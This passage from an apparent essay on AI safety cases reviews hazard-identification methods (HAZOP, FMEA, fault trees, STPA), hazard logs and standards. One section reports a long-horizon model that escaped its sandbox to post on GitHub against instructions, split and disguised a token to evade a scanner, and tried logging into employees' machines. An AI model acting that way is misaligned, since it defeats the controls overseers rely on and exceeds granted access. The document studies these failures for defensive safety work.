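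(20 × 20) / 10.4 ≈ 38.

The teams have found about 30 hazards, so the company believes that it has missed eight or nine, but it has missed 65. These teams worked independently, which real teams would struggle to do. People who look for hazards in AI read the same papers, start from the same lists of risks and may ask the same chatbot for ideas, so their findings overlap more, which lowers the estimate further.

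*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a study of 210 sets of safety tests, provides evidence of shared blind spots. It found only 33 that dealt with behaviours people anticipate but don't yet understand, and two that dealt with entirely unforeseen ones. The second number is unsurprising, since it is hard to write a test for something nobody has foreseen. The first is stronger evidence, because it shows that most test designers concentrate on risks they already understand well. Two teams that learn from these tests will probably miss the same things.

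The estimate also depends on what counts as one hazard. It is clear what counts as one fish, but "M helps with a cyberattack" could be one hazard or fifty. Suppose a reviewer rechecks the 12 matches and decides that three of them are different hazards with similar names. The overlap falls to nine, the estimated total rises to 40, and the estimated number missed rises from four to 11, although neither team has found anything new.

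More teams would improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate in software inspections. With more teams, a statistician can also use models in which some hazards are harder to find than others. But the estimate would still leave out any hazard that all the teams are bound to miss.

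Most of these errors make the estimate too low, so the method is better for showing that many hazards are missing than for showing that few are. If the two teams had only three hazards in common, the estimate would be 120, and the company would know that it had to keep looking. But an estimate of four missed hazards is weak evidence that only four are missing.

### Where the search starts

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases go wrong at the start. Safety engineers first define the system and its setting, then look for hazards. They assess and control the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and write the argument, and they revisit these steps for as long as the system exists. AI researchers, on this account, start with a few capabilities that already worry them, such as helping with biological weapons. Shortly before deployment, the researchers argue that the model is safe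 because tests have not found a problem. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would accept this as sufficient.

Considering a hazard early changes what a developer can do about it. One of their examples is a new design in which the model no longer reasons in text that people can read. Managers who consider this before training can avoid the hazard by choosing another design, but the week before release they can only work around it.

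A developer also has to keep searching for hazards because controls can create new ones. Feakins and colleagues suggest making a model less likely to help with weapons through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. This can also make the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The developer must then decide whether to accept that risk, which would be missing from its hazard list if it had closed the list before choosing the control.

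AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI researchers drop the methods those industries rely on, their record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to succeed in AI.

The criticism fits the worked examples better than the general proposals. Clymer and colleagues set out six steps, which start with defining the system and the outcomes to avoid, before anyone tests a capability. Buhl and colleagues tell developers to sketch the argument during development, so that they can see where a model needs more safeguards. The same paper wants developers to track measurable signs of risk after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but consider it too brief. They are right that nobody had yet shown in any detail what a safety case covering the whole life of a frontier model would look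 like.

### Who decides which harms count

A list of hazards can be complete only with respect to some set of harms. Clymer and colleagues count only very large losses as catastrophic. Feakins and colleagues ask when, under that definition, a hazard such as goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they wanted, would become a hazardous event. They ask whether this happens only when it could cause billions in damage, when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who would decide.

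Their definitions partly answer this question. A misspecified goal is a hazard regardless of how much harm it does, so it belongs on the list of hazards from the start. The amount of harm matters later, when the developer assesses the risk.

It is harder to settle who should decide which harms a safety case covers. Sycophancy could do psychological harm to a great many people without causing a catastrophe by Clymer and colleagues' definition. An engineer cannot work out from test results whether a safety case should cover that harm. If the developer alone decides, it can make its list of hazards complete by counting fewer harms. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need a part in deciding how much residual risk to tolerate. These groups also have good reason to want a say in which harms the case covers.

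Feakins and colleagues sketch in GSN what a better case might look like. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The two hazardous events below that claim are CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other aims. For each event, the sketch includes an argument that the developer controls it during development, during deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each stage. It therefore covers much more of the model's life than tests before release do.

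But Feakins and colleagues describe these as two of many hazardous events, so the top claim could be false even if a developer controlled both perfectly. That is harmless in an illustration, but anyone who used the sketch for a real system would have to add a completeness claim or limit the top claim to the two events. They would also need a sharper definition of deceptive alignment, which Feakins and colleagues say is less certain than the other event. Otherwise a reviewer could not tell whether the list covers a model that deliberately fails a test.

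### The case against a full list

Some would reply that a developer doesn't need to list every cause, because a short list of outcomes covers them all. M might attack a power grid because a customer asks it to, because its goal was misspecified or because it misreads an instruction. If M runs on a sealed computer with no outside connection, it can't carry out the attack in any of these cases, or in cases nobody has imagined. A control like this reduces u as well as the listed risks. An inability argument has the same appeal, since it doesn't matter why a model might try something it can't do.

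This is a good reason to prefer controls that work whatever the cause, but the case still needs a completeness claim. "Any event that kills 1,000 people or more" leaves out nothing of that size, but nobody can test for it directly. The developer has to break it down into capabilities that it can test, and might leave one out. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) say an inability argument assumes that the developer has mapped every capability that could let the system cause harm in its setting. They recommend putting a lot of work into the search, with varied experts and regular updates, but report that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness of threat modeling".

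Balesni and colleagues suggest that a developer can cope with missing tests by showing that a model which does badly on the existing tests would very probably do badly on the missing ones too. This can fail if the model's abilities are uneven, as can testing only the easiest cyberattacks.

A more radical objection is that an open-ended system has no finite list of hazards. CSIRO's *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls a full list before operation "infeasible" for AI, because people discover new capabilities and risks only by testing the system in conditions close to real use. In the argument it proposes, the developer claims only that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain setting and under certain controls, and shows that it can enforce limits on access and keep the system isolated. Whenever testing reveals a hazard, the developer explains the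 cause, fixes it and measures whether the remaining risk is below a threshold. The developer also keeps a record of the continuing search for hazards.

The total risk can be acceptable even if the list of missed hazards is endless. If the first missed hazard has a risk of 10⁻⁴ and each one after it has half the risk of the one before, they add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is exactly what the earlier example had left. But the company would need a reason to think that the risks shrink like this, because people find the obvious hazards first, and those aren't always the largest.

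The measurements in the CSIRO team's pattern concern hazards that someone has already found. Only the isolation and the limits on access address undiscovered hazards, so the argument depends mostly on those two measures. A developer can tighten them by offering the model only for a few specific uses, which Buhl and colleagues also suggest may be necessary. They point out that both the developer and society then lose the benefits of wider use.

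### What OpenAI's tests did not catch

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. While a limited group inside OpenAI used it under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI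 quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

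Neither event was close to a catastrophe, so a safety case that covered only disasters with 1,000 deaths or more could have remained valid despite both. A control argument would have to account for them, because it depends on the sandbox containing the model.

OpenAI had evidently foreseen that a model might reach outside its sandbox or misuse a credential, since it had built the sandbox to block outside access and a scanner to catch tokens. But the evaluations had not captured how long this model would keep trying. OpenAI does not say whether the failures fell under any of its published risk categories. Even if they did, the category alone would not have prompted anyone to test the sandbox against a model this persistent.

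That is a problem for the view that a short list of outcomes is enough. Such a list would include "the model acts outside its sandbox", and the control against that outcome failed even though it was supposed to work whatever the model's reason for trying.

The incident better supports the CSIRO team's view. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers must combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to stop. The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

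OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. The replay is decent evidence about hazards OpenAI now knows about, but weak evidence about hazards it has not yet found. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but several weeks is a short time in which to look for rare events.

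These events also give some support to Feakins and colleagues. They all happened inside the company before any general release, and the contest entry came out of an internal evaluation, so a safety case that started with the decision to sell the model would have come too late.

Monitored use worked as a way to find hazards because the first failures were small. Even then, OpenAI could not take back the method once other contestants had copied it. Before that internal use began, a developer in OpenAI's position could have listed sandbox escape as a hazard and named the sandbox as the control. The list would have been complete in that respect, but the argument would still have been wrong. The completeness claim must therefore cover how each control might fail, as well as the hazards the controls are meant to stop.

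## How hazards are identified systematically

Engineers have several methods for finding the hazards in a system and the ways its controls could fail. The best known are HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA. Each gives a team a fixed set of questions to work through, so the search depends less on what people happen to think of. Because the questions differ, the hazards a team is likely to miss depend on the method it uses.

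An ordinary chatbot can illustrate how these methods work. Anyone with an email address can open an account. A filter scores messages for signs that a user plans to hurt someone, and can block a reply or suspend the account. A small safety team sets the filter's rules and hears appeals.

### HAZOP and its guide words

HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", came out of the British chemical industry in the 1960s. A team uses detailed drawings of the process to divide it into parts, such as a pipe between two tanks. For each part, the team writes down what the designers intended, such as 100 litres of acid a minute through the pipe. It then applies a list of guide words to that intention: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. "No" gives no flow, "reverse" gives acid running backwards, and "as well as" gives acid with something else in it. For each deviation that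 could really happen, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action needed in a long table.

One component of the chatbot is the link that carries messages to the filter. The guide word "no" prompts the team to ask whether the chatbot still replies when the filter is offline. "Part of" might reveal that the filter receives only the latest message and misses a request spread over ten messages. For software, teams often add "early" and "late", because the filter's result could arrive after the user has read the reply.

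HAZOP works less well when the design intention itself is the problem. The chatbot's designers intended anyone to be able to sign up in ten seconds. A suspended user who opens a new account is using the sign-up page as intended, so there is no deviation for the team to find with a guide word. Teams also tend to consider deviations one at a time and can miss harm that requires two at once.

### FMEA and its scores

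Clymer and colleagues modelled their six steps on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes. The team starts from the components, listing what each one does and the ways it could fail, called failure modes. It then scores from 1 to 10 how severe each failure's effect would be, how likely the cause is to occur, and how likely the existing controls are to detect the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first. A detection score of 10 has to mean that the controls would almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues reverse this scale, but then better detection would raise the risk priority number.

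Suppose the filter sometimes suspends harmless users. The team scores this failure 3 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 4 for detection, and multiplies the scores to get 72. The filter might also miss a plan to poison a city's water supply, which scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection. The product is only 50, so the false suspensions rank higher. Multiplying is misleading because the scores put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are. Poisoning a city might be a million times as bad as annoying a customer, but its severity score is only about three times as high. A team concerned about catastrophes would have to rank failures by severity before multiplying the scores.

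FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every component works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven ashore. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did on the ferries. No component had failed, but the cars were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. Clymer and colleagues' sixth step, on interactions between subsystems, is meant to cover such accidents.

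### Fault trees and bow-ties

Engineers draw a fault tree by starting from an event they want to prevent and working backwards to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For the chatbot, the event at the top could be a user getting working instructions for making a poison. This requires the model to write the instructions AND the filter to let them through. The filter lets them through if it misclassifies the message OR is offline.

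With probabilities attached, the tree gives a number. Suppose that the model writes the instructions in 1 in 50 attempts, and that the filter misjudges 1 message in 100 and is offline for 1 in 1,000. The chance that an attempt succeeds is about

0.02 × 0.011 = 0.00022,

or roughly 1 in 4,500. But this is right only if the two failures are independent, and a disguise that fools the model may well fool the filter. If the filter misjudges half of the requests that get past the model, the chance is about 1 in 100, some 45 times as high.

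A bow-tie diagram has the hazardous event in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Engineers mark the barriers on each line, including those on the left that should prevent the event, such as the model's training to refuse, and those on the right that limit the harm afterwards, such as suspending the account before the user can ask a follow-up question. A manager can quickly see which paths have only one barrier.

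Barriers that look separate may share a weakness. Leveson and Thomas give the example of lithium-ion batteries on a passenger aircraft. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a smoke-removal system, which would be a barrier on the right of a bow-tie diagram, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

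Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams don't help a team choose the event to start from, so they are better for finding new routes to a known event than for finding new events.

### From diagrams to a number

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome, and adding up the harmful branches gives the total risk. An engineer may have years of failure records for a valve, but analysts adapting the method to AI have to rely much more on capability tests, reports of misuse and expert judgement.

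A quantitative risk model for AI misuse works in much the same way. Suppose that 100 criminals a year would use the chatbot to plan a certain kind of attack, that its help raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points, and that a successful attack costs £10 million. The extra harm is

100 × 0.02 × £10 million = £20 million a year.

If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anything from £2.5 million to £160 million. Even a range this wide can settle some decisions, and a reviewer can see which estimate to challenge. However, the total leaves out any scenario that nobody modelled.

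Leveson and Thomas raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that failures can be given probabilities only if they vary at random, and that failures of software and people do not. This is convincing for a design flaw, which is either present or absent. It is less convincing for the chatbot, because thousands of users phrase their requests differently and the company can count how often one gets through. But if users learn from each refusal and change their tactics, last month's count may be a poor predictor of next month's.

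### STPA, worked through on the chatbot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any component has broken. It is therefore relevant to OpenAI's sandbox, where the company had identified the danger but the control failed.

The team starts by asking the people with a stake in the system what they could not accept losing. For the chatbot, one loss is:

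L-1: People die or suffer injuries.

It then names the hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough, which is narrower than "a potential source of harm". One hazard is:

H-1: The service is helping a user who plans to injure people. [L-1]

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, without referring to individual components. A hazard also has to be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify, because aircraft have to fly. Similarly, "the model knows chemistry" cannot be a hazard for a chatbot that helps students with chemistry homework. A developer whose framework lists dangerous capabilities would also have to describe the situation in which each capability does harm.

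Analysts restate the hazard as a constraint: the service must not help a user who plans to injure people. In the remaining steps, they look for ways the system could break this constraint.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The safety team controls the filter by setting its rules, and the filter controls accounts by suspending them. The filter receives messages as feedback, and the safety team receives appeals. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw. Here, the safety team hears from suspended users but never sees the conversations that the filter passed as harmless, so it cannot learn what the filter misses.

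The team then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "suspend the account", these are:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The filter does not suspend an account while its user is collecting instructions for an attack | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The filter suspends an account while its user is asking what to do about an overdose | None listed |
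| Mistimed | The filter suspends an account after its user has received the last of the instructions | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The filter lifts a suspension after a day, while the user is still planning the attack | H-1 |

Cutting off someone who is asking about an overdose could lead to a death, but it is unrelated to H-1. When an unsafe action matches no hazard on the list, Leveson and Thomas advise the team to consider whether one is missing. The team therefore adds H-2, that a user in an emergency loses access to help. People analysing a misuse filter could easily have overlooked this hazard.

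Leveson and Thomas say that STPA's four categories are "provably complete", but this applies only to the types of unsafe action. A team can still overlook a controller, a control action or a situation in which an action would be unsafe, so STPA does not by itself establish the completeness claim.

In the last step, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the filter might fail to suspend someone who is planning an attack because it scores each message by itself, so that a request spread over 30 messages looks harmless. The company may also have upgraded the chatbot but kept a filter designed for the old one. In a separate type of scenario, the control action is correct but does not have its intended effect, for example because the suspended user continues from a second account. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts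 scenarios into four classes and has the team sketch broad ones in every class before refining any of them. This should make the team less likely to stop at the first plausible cause.

The scenario with 30 messages leads to a safety requirement that, before the chatbot replies, the filter must score all of the account's messages from the past 30 days together and suspend the account if the score is over the limit. In the safety case, this requirement supports the claim that if users spread a dangerous request over several messages, the filter suspends them before they have received enough to act on. The evidence would be tests in which red-teamers split up their requests. The claim could be false even if the engineers met the requirement, because an attacker could wait 31 days between messages.

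STPA also has gaps. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how a fire would spread between components. The team can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is below a numerical limit. The results also depend heavily on where the team draws the boundary of the system. A team that includes only the chat service may never ask what happens if someone steals the model.

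### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI analysed Codex, an early model for writing computer code. OpenAI tested the model's capabilities before looking for hazards, an order that Feakins and colleagues criticise in later AI work. The order made sense for Codex because engineers analysing hazards normally know roughly what their system can do, and nobody knew this about language models. The tests showed, for example, that Codex could handle two or three related variables but performed poorly with four or more.

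In the hazard analysis of Codex, hazards were identified under six headings, from the model's uses to its economic and environmental effects. Each hazard was rated for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and each combination of ratings led to a decision. The hazard that Codex would complete buggy code with more bugs was rated 2B, which meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". Security tools and training against malicious suggestions lowered the rating to 2C, which meant senior managers could accept or reject the risk.

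Another entry concerned malicious groups using Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write anything so complex. With limits on the amount and complexity of code users could request, the rating became 3E, which lowers the severity but not the probability. It is hard to see how limiting requests would make the resulting deaths less serious. The original rating also depended entirely on Codex's limited ability. If a better model had raised the probability by one step, senior managers would have had to decide whether to accept the risk, and an increase of two steps would have meant stopping.

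Shalaleh Rismani, who led the 2022 study that sets out FMEA, also led two studies that use these methods. One of them, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. It covered the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with others in a product, and its use by artists. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built, evaluated or managed such models. Most of the problems they report came from processes and interactions around the model, and they found these without detailed information about the model itself. They describe the work as illustrative rather than a full analysis.

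In the other study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on an algorithm that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system for people with diabetes, and image generators for storyboards. The steps worked for all three but needed adapting, most obviously because people cannot see how some models reach their outputs. Deciding what counts as a loss, which is part of the first step, was also a problem because people disagree about which images are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues report that STPA helped them find hazards that build up from separate small issues and trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it. They based this on their own experience of doing the analyses, which is a reasonable way to develop a method but weak evidence that it is better than another.

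*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI systems escaping human control. It derives the constraint that safeguards must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A developer can check this only if it has measured the relevant ability, which for OpenAI's sandbox was persistence.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that hazards and loss scenarios depend on the details of each system. An outside researcher can supply a generic list, but the full analysis requires access to the developer's real control structure. Engineers can usually match each step of STPA to designed components, but *RL-STPA* (2026) has to reinterpret the steps for systems that learn their behaviour by trial and error.

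### Do these methods find more than experts in a room?

Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried one such method, STPA, and concluded that it can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

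Workshops have strengths: a biologist might tell the team that a laboratory technique has just become easier, which they could not learn from any set of guide words, and forecasters can estimate how likely an event is, which STPA provides no way to do. The main advantage of a systematic method is the record it leaves. After a workshop, a reviewer gets a list of whatever came up. STPA adds a table of control actions with four questions about each, so the reviewer can also ask why a cell is empty. A developer can invite the same experts to fill in the table.

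The 2022 interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies show how informal hazard identification can be. The practitioners assessed social and ethical risks, and usually started by surveying known harms from related technologies and brainstorming. One researcher asked how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". The practitioners saw value in the structure of FMEA and STPA but also obstacles to using them in a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, since the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes and discussed it for ten. Many of the difficulties they described were organizational. Product teams wanted to launch, some ethics reviews were optional, and the people who found a problem often had no power to fix it.

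Leveson and Thomas make the boldest claim for STPA. They write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA's close relative FMECA, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

That last kind of test is the most convincing, because the right answer is known and the analysts cannot work backwards from it. The rest of the claim needs more caution, because Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better, since a team could lengthen it with trivial scenarios. Most of the systems were machines with designed software, so the results may not carry over to a model that learned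 its behaviour.

None of the AI studies compared a systematic method with an ordinary expert workshop on the same system. A developer could do this using an incident like the sandbox escape. One team would apply STPA to a description of the system from before the incident, while a similar team would hold a workshop with the same information and number of hours. Judges who did not know which team had written which list would check whether each list included the route the model took. A single incident would prove little, but ten or twenty would be informative. Until someone does this, the case for systematic methods in AI rests on experience in other fields and on the plausible idea that people overlook less when they have to answer specific questions.

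### What the work costs, and how much a language model could do

The lead researcher in the 2023 image-generator study spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the interviews and workshops. For the insulin system in the 2024 study, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and identified defects. Finding those defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." That estimate relies on hindsight, which makes incidents look easier to prevent than they were.

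If "part-time" means half-time, the Google pilot took five person-months, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Delay is probably a bigger worry than cost for a developer that releases several models a year. But much of the control structure stays the same from one model to the next, so the team can concentrate on what has changed.

A language model could do some of the repetitive work. A system with 40 control actions has 160 cells to fill in, many of them several times for different situations. Mylius suggests that a systematic method increases the share of the analysis that language models can do. A draft answer to "what if the suspension ends too soon?" should also be easier to check than one to "what could go wrong?"

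However, a language model's information about how a company works is limited to what people give it. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews doubted that risk assessment would be easy to automate, because it required real conversations with the product team. Using a model is a particular problem in safety cases about scheming, because a model that was hiding its aims would be helping to list the ways it might be caught. The developer could use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, but the suggestions would be less imaginative.

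### The hazard log

A team that finds a hazard in March needs to make sure that somebody has dealt with it by the release in June. Engineers use a hazard log for this, a running record of each hazard and what people are doing about it. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a management tool, which may be linked to a tracking system that assigns the actions. An entry for the chatbot, using the ratings from the Codex analysis, might look like this:

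| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: The service is helping a user who plans to injure people |
| Cause | The filter scores each message by itself |
| Rating before control | 1C: unacceptable |
| Control | Score 30 days of messages together |
| Expected rating after control | 1D: senior managers decide |
| Check | Red-team test with split requests, repeated after each upgrade |
| Owner | Head of the safety team |
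| Status | Open: test not finished |

The safety case uses each part of the log entry. The hazard goes on the list that the safety case claims is complete. The control leads to a claim, and the test result will be the evidence for it. The expected rating is the residual risk. The company cannot honestly make the claim about the control while the entry is open. A reviewer can also compare the two documents, and any hazard that is in the log but not in the safety case needs an explanation.

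The table that Khlaaf and colleagues published for Codex has most of these fields, including the effect of each control and how to verify it, but lacks fields for owner and status. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs because they publish evaluations, system cards and blog posts about safety concerns. These would help to fill a log, but a system card describes one model at the time of its release, and a reader of the next card may not be able to tell what happened to a problem described in the last one.

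If the entries have dates, the log can provide some evidence about what is still missing. Suppose the team records 40 hazards in the first month, 12 in the second and 2 in the third. That could mean few are left, or that the team keeps asking the same questions. The company can find out by bringing in new people with a different method. If they add 15 hazards in the fourth month, the search was much less complete than it looked.

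## What conformance to standards can show

Some methods for finding hazards have their own standards, such as IEC 61882 for HAZOP and IEC 61025 for fault trees. A developer that followed IEC 61882 when running a HAZOP on its chatbot could report this in its safety case.

A developer can use standards conformance in a safety case as the main argument that the system is safe, as a reason to trust other evidence, or as proof that it has met a legal minimum. Each use depends on a further premise, which the developer has to support with something other than the certificate.

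### From "it meets the standard" to "it is safe"

As a main argument about the hypothetical model M, the claim might run:

1. M meets standard X.
2. If a system like M meets X, its risk from hazard h is acceptable.
3. Therefore M's risk from h is acceptable.

A certificate supports only the first line. The second line, that the standard is adequate, must hold for this system and this hazard. A standard for filters might be adequate for a chatbot that answers one question at a time but useless for a model that works alone for a week. European railway regulation, from which Buhl and colleagues took their three kinds of argument, accepts a code of practice as the control for a hazard only if the industry widely recognises the code and it is relevant to that hazard. To conclude that M is safe overall, the company must also make the completeness claim, in this case that the standards it meets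 deal with every hazard large enough to matter.

In older industries, experience can support the claim of adequacy. Suppose that 10,000 lifts built to one standard have each run for 20 years without a fatal fall. That makes 200,000 lift-years, so engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below

3 / 200,000 = 0.000015 a year,

or about 1 in 67,000. A new lift can borrow this record because it closely resembles the old ones. Now suppose that 20 frontier models had all followed one standard for two years without a catastrophe. The same calculation gives 3/40, or 7.5% a year, which is far too high to reassure anyone. The next model might also differ from those 20 in exactly the ways that matter.

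Conformance can more easily support confidence in other evidence. If M's testers follow a good standard for running a laboratory, a reviewer has more reason to believe their results. This also assumes that following the standard makes this kind of evidence more reliable, which is plausible for record-keeping and for handling samples or data. But conformance cannot make the evidence more relevant, because testers can follow the standard carefully and still measure the wrong ability.

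The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how the EU uses "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader presumes that the system is unsafe. A developer arguing that a system is safe because it is legal would need the premise that the law requires enough safety from a system of that kind.

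### Should safety cases become hard standards?

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and history gives this view some support. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance used to mean following specific rules for the design of a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess safety comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. A safety case that relied mainly on meeting a standard would have the same problem.

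Clymer and colleagues have the opposite worry, that judging a whole safety case may not be objective enough, so they want hard standards, meaning clear-cut requirements, wherever possible. Their example from aviation is a requirement that a navigation system place the aircraft within a circle of radius 10 nautical miles, at a specified reliability.

Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to spell out the argument behind each standard. As an example, they reconstruct the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2023 promise to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The reasoning is that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if the company has both secured its weights and monitored its actions on the company's servers well enough.

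This reconstruction shows that the argument requires more than the promise does. A company with a model that can replicate would keep the promise by securing the weights, even if it hardly monitored the model, but the argument requires both. The argument also covers only one hazard, since a model that cannot replicate might still help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic had made other promises too, but a regulator that turned this one into a standard without considering the reasoning behind it could easily miss both problems.

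Feakins and colleagues consider hard standards too rigid for safety cases, but they still regret that AI has so few standards from which engineers could derive safety requirements. They call this shortage one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases.

Aviation shows what AI is missing. As Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), the industry limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Regulators derived the figure from a record of about one serious accident per million hours, roughly a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ an hour for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally:

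10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ an hour for each.

An engineer designing a flight computer can use this standard to work out how reliable each backup needs to be. The number 100 was an assumption, so even this standard depends on a guess about how many hazards there are. Frontier AI has no accident record to start from.

The two sides could agree on standards for parts of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for the individual hazards behind developers' safety levels, and Clymer and colleagues want hard standards only "where appropriate". A hard standard for how to store weights, or for how much effort testers should put into bringing out a model's abilities, settles one small claim and leaves the rest of the argument open. But setting one for the whole argument would be a mistake while nobody knows which arguments work. The two sides would still disagree about what should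 happen when a developer thinks it has a better method than the standard.

### Standards as the floor

Under British regulation, relevant good practice is the minimum. A duty holder may depart from it only for something at least as good, and the ALARP argument continues from there. HSE takes good practice from its approved codes of practice, its own guidance, published standards, and guidance by trade and professional bodies. A published standard counts only if HSE judges that following it properly, in the kind of case at hand, satisfies the law. The regulator therefore examines whether the standard is adequate instead of leaving that to the company.

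Suppose a regulator has recognised round-the-clock monitoring by an independent team as good practice for models like M. The team costs £2 million a year, and the company estimates that it would prevent £100,000 of expected harm. By that estimate, the cost is 20 times the benefit, and the company could call it grossly disproportionate. But the floor still applies, so the company has to hire the team or find an equally good measure. If the company has underestimated the risk by a factor of 50, the floor protects the public from that mistake.

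After hiring the team, the company still has to ask what else is reasonably practicable. A second filter that costs £150,000 and prevents £50,000 of harm might be reasonably practicable, even though it isn't in any standard.

A floor is most useful where risk estimates are worst, and they are very bad for frontier AI. Unfortunately, this is also where a regulator has the fewest good practices to recognise. If developers choose the standards themselves, they can set the floor as low as they like. A regulator that adopted whatever most developers do could turn a shared bad habit into the official minimum.

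### What the existing standards cover

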